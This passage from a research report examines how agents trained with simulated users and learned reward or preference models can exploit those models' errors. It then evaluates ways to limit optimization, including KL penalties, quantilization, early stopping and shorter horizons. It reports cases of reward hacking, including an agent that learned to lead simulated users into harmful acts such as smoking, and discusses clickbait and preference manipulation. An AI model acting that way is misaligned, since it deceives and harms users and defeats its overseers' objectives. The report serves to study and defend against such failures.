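Other researchers train simulators to be less helpful. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations. In some of these, people had also recorded why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. The researchers used these records to identify 13 common behaviours, such as hiding what would count as a good answer, gradually changing the requirements and failing to answer clarifying questions. They then rewarded the simulator for showing these behaviours at suitable moments.

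They then trained one agent with *MIMESIS* and another with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, and tested both with nine simulators used in neither agent's training. Averaged over eight kinds of task, the *MIMESIS*-trained agent scored 29.5 and the GPT-5.5-trained agent 26.1. The *MIMESIS*-trained agent scored higher with all nine simulators, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. This consistency is good evidence that training with *MIMESIS* helped with unfamiliar simulators, but no people tested the agents. The comparison also omits each agent's score with its own training simulator, so it doesn't show whether the GPT-5.5-trained agent had exploited GPT-5.5 or had simply learned less from it.

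In their one comparison with people, Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of customer-service tasks with real users and in 82.4 to 84.4 percent when three leading general-purpose models played the user. With purpose-built simulators, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users. However, Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6 percent rate with people when GPT-5.2 was the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, some of the difference between real and simulated users could come from comparing two different agents.

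A further step raised the average to 31.1. After each exchange, a coaching model read the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, then wrote a note on how the agent could have done better. Training used these notes to make the agent's better wording more likely. The simulator generates the private thoughts, so coaching makes the agent depend more heavily on the simulator. In a persuasion task, the simulator could generate a false thought about what changed the user's mind, and the coaching model could pass it directly to the agent as advice.

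Bao and colleagues made users less informative in a simpler way, by replacing a random share of the sentences in each user's replies with the word "inaudible" before the agent read them. The user's goals and knowledge stayed the same. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter agent completed retail tasks.

| Training | All of the user's sentences reach the agent | About 40 percent are missing |
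|---|---|---|
| Full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| About 40 percent of sentences missing | 47.1% | 39.2% |

Training the agent with incomplete replies didn't help it deal with them, and seems to have made it worse at dealing with complete ones. Telling agents that replies might be incomplete didn't help much either. In a separate set of booking tasks, this warning made them ask about missing information five times as often, but their success rates changed by less than two points.

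The harder user helped only when Bao and colleagues also changed how the agent learns. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task requires, what is missing and how it is trying to find out. Training then compares the choices the agent made in similar situations across different attempts, instead of giving every step in a conversation the same credit. On the booking tasks, this raised a 2-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 72.0 to 76.8 percent when the user gave incomplete replies.

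All the users in that study were simulated too. Deleting sentences does not change how the simulator reacts, so if a simulated customer gives in to flattery too easily, the agent can still learn to flatter, although it will sometimes miss the reply.

### From response habits to preference change

Most of the errors in these experiments concern what users say or approve of, not how their preferences change. The simulated users in the studies by Zeng, Suh, Wang and Bao and their colleagues have fixed goals, such as a correct booking or a finished document. An agent can exploit such a user's habit of giving hints, but it can't exploit a mistake about how the user's preferences change, because they stay the same throughout the simulation. *MIMESIS* does train its simulated users to revise their requirements, but as a habit of difficult users rather than an effect of the agent's influence.

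The setting in which Williams and colleagues' agent gave advice about harmful acts comes closest to the subject of this report. A simulated user might, for example, be unsure whether to try smoking. The agent's message affected the user's decision, and users who went ahead had a good experience and could then rate the agent more highly. With training, the agent came to exploit this and became much more likely to lead users into the harmful act. Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic because it makes the harmful act a good experience. The agent therefore learned to influence a simulated person's choice because the simulation rested on a doubtful assumption about how that choice would turn out.

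This still differs from exploiting a preference-dynamics model in three ways. The researchers deliberately built the assumption into the simulation, so it wasn't an error in a model learned from data. They measured a single decision, not a lasting change in what someone wants. And the agent wasn't penalized for changing the user, so it had no reason to look for changes that a model would fail to predict.

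Which simulator errors would be dangerous also depends on the agent's training objective. An agent trained for task success or approval benefits from a simulated user who is too easily led. With a penalty on preference change, such a user would make the agent too cautious, because the simulation would exaggerate its influence. The danger under that penalty is a simulated user whose preferences stay the same when a real person's would change, as can happen when a prompt fixes the user's goal. Making simulated users more stubborn can help with customer-service training, but it could therefore make a preference penalty easier to exploit.

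The experiment by Moore and colleagues suggests that prompted simulators misjudge influence, but it measured existing persuaders and didn't train an agent to exploit the error.

Researchers could test for exploitation directly by training an agent to maximize engagement minus the preference change that one simulator predicts, and saving copies of the agent during training. They would then measure people's preferences before and after they used each copy. If the agent was learning to exploit the simulator, the predicted change would shrink during training while the measured change stayed the same or grew. This test would be much slower than checking a database because some changes take weeks to appear. The later copies might also harm the people who tested them. Researchers could begin by testing the copies on a second simulator, but only if it had learned from different evidence about how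 people change.

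## Limiting how hard the policy optimizes

A policy can exploit an error in a preference-dynamics model only by moving from its starting behaviour towards whatever the model overrates. A designer who can't correct the errors could therefore limit that movement by keeping the policy close to a trusted one, ending training early, or counting reward over fewer steps. Each limit gives up some of the improvement that further optimization might have brought.

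### How the true score peaks and falls

Overoptimization occurs when further training raises a policy's score under a model but lowers its true score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in language models using reward models, which learn to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimized policies against the smaller models.

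They measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the starting one. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. If the starting policy gave a reply half the time and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

Let *d* be the square root of the divergence. The true score followed one curve for best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one the model scores highest, and another for reinforcement learning:

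best-of-*n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the size of the reward model and how much data it learned from. For example, with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 and returns to zero at 25. The researchers chose this curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

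Larger reward models and more data raised the true score. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* to reach its highest true score, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method could be far too loose for the other. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain why the true score fell after its peak, because they would only make it rise more slowly than the reward model's score.

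Methods that learn directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits the results of these methods when GPT-4's judgements are used as the true score.

More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. They prove that the gain in true score is at most

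*σ*√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *K* is the largest divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, *σ* is the spread of true scores, and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this limit, so *K* should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best true score grew roughly with the square root of log *M*. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, 500 times as much data would increase it by only about 40 percent.

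The proof assumes normally distributed rewards, and the tests used neither human preferences nor policies trained by reinforcement learning. If the result carries over to preference change, the relevant *M* is the number of informative measurements of that change. A platform with a billion clicks but only 1,000 such measurements should allow about a third of the divergence it would allow if *M* were the number of clicks.

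### Staying close to a reference policy

The usual way to limit distance is to subtract the divergence from the score, multiplied by a weight *w*. The best policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to

(reference policy's probability) × e^(model's score/*w*)

The video service's year-old model scores politics at 4.0 and sport at 3.8, but their true scores are 3.2 and 4.6. Without a limit, the new policy shows only politics, for a true score of 3.2. With *w* = 1 and a reference policy that shows equal amounts of each, it shows politics 55 percent of the time, for a true score of 3.83. If the model were accurate, the policy would show only sport without the limit and score 4.6. With the limit, it would show sport 80 percent of the time and score 4.32. The limit therefore raises the true score by 0.63 points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 0.28 when the model is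 right.

Limiting optimization weakens the effect of the learned model's error but doesn't change its direction. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that when the reference policy is equally likely to produce two outputs, the model's score alone determines which one the new policy favours.

The reference policy must also be safe. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses training with imperfect automatic checks, notes that a small divergence guarantees little exploitation only if the reference policy rarely does what the checks wrongly reward. Suppose a chatbot's warm replies change preferences in a way that its model of preference change leaves out. Making every reply warm requires a divergence of 2.3 per reply if the reference chatbot is warm in 10 percent of replies, but only 0.11 if it is warm in 90 percent.

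Staying close to a poor reference policy can also prevent improvement. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a strong penalty limits the policy to roughly what its reference can achieve, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training would have reduced exploitation by itself, but a stronger KL penalty removed this benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

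The route a policy takes during training also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. In theory, *k* rounds of this give the same best policy as one round with the weight on the divergence penalty divided by *k*. In practice, the reward model's scores were similar, but the true scores were significantly higher with replacement. Divergence from the original policy is therefore an incomplete measure of risk. With a preference penalty, though, each replacement could make behaviour that has already changed people the new standard.

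### When the model's errors have heavy tails

A limit on divergence can fail completely if very large errors are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they grow. They prove that if the model's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy can have an arbitrarily high score at an arbitrarily small divergence. If true value isn't also heavy-tailed, this policy's true value is barely higher than the reference policy's.

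For example, suppose the model's overestimates follow a power law, so that under the reference policy the chance of overestimating an interaction by more than *t* points is 1/*t*². A new policy raises that chance to 1/*t* and otherwise behaves as before. The last column shows the largest possible rise in the average overestimate at the same divergence if errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

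| *t* | Chance under the reference policy | Chance under the new policy | Divergence | Rise in average overestimate | Largest rise with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 0.144 | 1.6 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.036 | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.11 |

Tightening the limit steadily reduces the possible overestimate when errors are normally distributed, but when they follow a power law, the policy can stay within a tighter limit by choosing rarer interactions with larger errors.

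The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models for language models, and the results were mostly consistent with light tails. When they searched for text that one of the models overrated, they found little to exploit. Using the best text in 1 percent of replies would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true value indefinitely. But they think real errors probably aren't independent of true value.

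A designer can rule out the extreme case by limiting how high a score can go. The 2022 recommender experiment did this implicitly. Each of its three scores was a cosine between −1 and 1, so none could be wrong by more than 2 at any step. But errors within those limits could still make a manipulative policy score higher than a safe one.

### Choosing from the best tenth

In the last row of the table, the new policy makes some interactions about 1,000 times as common, although the divergence is tiny. Quantilization prevents this by limiting how much more likely any single action can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), summarizes the method:

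1. The designer chooses a reference policy, such as one that imitates what people would do.
2. The system ranks that policy's possible actions by the model's score.
3. It picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities.

No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the expected value of any harm that the model leaves out is at most 1/*q* times what it was, as long as the harm is never negative. With *q* = 0.1, the bound is ten times the reference policy's expected harm. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee, because drawing *n* actions makes each at most *n* times as likely to be chosen.

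Suppose a recommender's reference policy is equally likely to pick any of 1,000 plans for a user's next month, and one of them does 100 points of harm that the model fails to predict. The reference policy's expected harm is 0.1. If the model gives the harmful plan the highest score, a policy that maximizes the score always picks it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks it one time in 100, so its expected harm is 1, ten times the reference policy's.

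But if 100 of the 1,000 plans are equally harmful and the model ranks them highest, the quantilizer always picks one of them. The reference policy's expected harm is 10, so the quantilizer's harm of 100 still satisfies the bound. A platform's most convenient reference policy is its existing recommender, which may already manipulate people occasionally. Choosing a plan at random from the top tenth can make that manipulation constant.

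Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. If a system picks each of ten recommendations separately from the top tenth, some sequences can become 10^10 times as likely as under the reference policy. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy, but the designer still has to supply a reference policy with low expected harm.

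A very small *q* can also make the method useless. If errors are heavy-tailed, the actions with the highest scores are mostly the model's largest mistakes. Kwa and colleagues study the closely related case of selecting only outcomes above a score threshold. They prove that as the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outcomes eventually falls back to that of the reference policy.

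### Stopping before the true score falls

In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, stopping training early had much the same effect as a KL penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The simplest approach is to save copies of the policy during training, test each with real users, and keep the one with the highest true score. In the *LOGIGEN* experiment, testing with a second simulated customer would have suggested stopping at about step 600 to 700. When studying preference change, tests with real users would be slow and could harm participants.

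*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a rule that doesn't require knowing the true reward. It uses the geometric picture described earlier, in which training moves a policy through a many-sided solid. The designer does need an upper limit *θ* on the angle between two directions: the one in which the proxy (here, the model's score) rises fastest and the one in which the true reward rises fastest.

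If training currently moves at an angle *φ* to the proxy's direction, each unit of movement raises the proxy by cos *φ* times its maximum rate. In the worst case, the angle to the true reward's direction is *φ* + *θ*. Once that exceeds 90 degrees, the true reward could be falling. The designer should therefore stop as soon as

(gain in proxy per unit of movement)/(maximum gain per unit) < sin *θ*

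Training stops when the rate of gain falls below half its maximum if *θ* is 30 degrees, or below 87 percent of its maximum if *θ* is 60 degrees. *φ* increases as training reaches more sides of the solid, so a less accurate proxy leads to an earlier stop.

Karwowski and colleagues, who developed the rule, tested it in small simulated environments with randomly chosen rewards. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. The rule prevented every fall but gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

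The guarantee requires *θ* to be at least as large as the real angle. If *θ* is too small, the result can be as bad as training without the rule. In comments on the post that introduces *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, one reader objects that the rule might stop training too early to be useful. In the reader's example, a video-game character is rewarded for moving right, which initially makes it more likely to fall into a pit. A rule that guards against a secret reward for falling would stop training before the character learned to jump. Another reader replies that limiting the angle rules out goals so opposed to the proxy, but agrees that estimating the angle is a big open question.

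A recommender's log is a poor source for that estimate. The angle compares the two rewards across all states and actions, but the log mostly contains common ones, where the model tends to be accurate, so an estimate from the log would probably be too small. The guarantee can also fail if the model is wrong about where actions lead, because the angle doesn't measure that error.

### Shortening the horizon

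Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe how a policy's horizon affects whether it learns to influence people. If changing a person takes at least 20 steps, a policy trained over a 10-step horizon can't learn to do it from the rewards it sees. Influence also often lowers reward at first, and a short horizon may leave too little time to make up the loss. In their conspiracy example, influence increases total reward only when the horizon exceeds two steps. Their theorem on long horizons extends this result to permanent changes that raise the long-run average reward.

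The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a short horizon can leave out harm that influence causes later. Their example is clickbait, which gets more engagement at first but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. Suppose an ordinary video earns 5 points from a trusting user and clickbait earns 8. After the first clickbait, the user never regains trust, so clickbait earns 3 points and an ordinary video earns 2. The table gives the highest possible total after each first choice.

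| Horizon in steps | Clickbait first | Ordinary video first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 11 | 13 |
| 3 | 14 | 18 |
| 10 | 35 | 53 |

A myopic policy shows clickbait. With any longer horizon, the best plan shows ordinary videos until the last step, then clickbait. If the system replans at every step, it never reaches a plan's last step, so it never shows clickbait. The theorem doesn't apply here because losing trust lowers the long-run average from 5 to 3. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

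A longer horizon helps in this case only because distrust eventually reduces engagement. If people kept clicking just as much after clickbait had changed them, the harm would not show up in engagement over any horizon. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon can't reliably remove all incentives to influence people.

A short horizon can also leave out most of a preference penalty. For example, a video might earn 1 point today and shift a viewer's preferences by 0.1 in each of the next ten weeks, with a penalty of 4 points per unit of shift. Over one week it scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the policy shows it, but over ten weeks it scores 1 − 4 = −3. Training with the one-week horizon ignores nine tenths of the preference change, even if the model predicts all of it correctly.

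A shorter horizon limits how far the model's errors can build up over an interaction. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that true reward fell less for myopic agents. But a shorter horizon also rules out useful long-term plans, such as teaching someone a difficult subject.

### Which failures the limits address

Limits on how hard the policy optimizes are most useful when the policy has to change a lot to exploit an error. They help less when a small change is enough or the starting policy is already harmful.

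| Failure | Distance limit or quantilization | Early stopping | Shorter horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering users into states the model predicts badly | Strong help if the reference policy produced the log and is safe | Helps if the policy reaches the error only late in training | Less time to steer people and for errors to build up |
| Using influence the model leaves out | Helps only if the reference policy rarely uses that influence | Helps if training learns that influence slowly | Removes slow influence, but not an immediate effect |
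| Shaping the data for retraining | Slows the change if the original reference stays fixed | Reduces the change in each cycle | Removes the reward for shaping later data, unless selection between policies restores it |
| Using an out-of-date model | Reduces new exploitation, but can't correct harm the reference policy has begun to cause | Reduces new exploitation | Little help, and it can hide delayed effects |

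For a preference penalty, a fixed limit on distance from the reference policy seems the most useful of these methods, provided that people have checked how the reference policy affects users. Quantilization gives a clearer guarantee about rare, severe harm, but applying it to whole interactions is harder than adding a KL penalty to existing training. Early stopping has few drawbacks when the designer can measure the true score, but measuring it is the main difficulty with preference change. Shortening the horizon makes sense against influence that is known to be slow, but the designer then has to check separately for delayed harm.

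A company that retrains its policy also has to apply the limit across cycles. Suppose it uses quantilization with *q* = 0.5 and makes each new policy the reference for the next. A harmful action can become twice as likely in each cycle, or up to 1,024 times as likely after ten. Keeping the original policy as the reference would limit every action to twice its original probability, including good recommendations.
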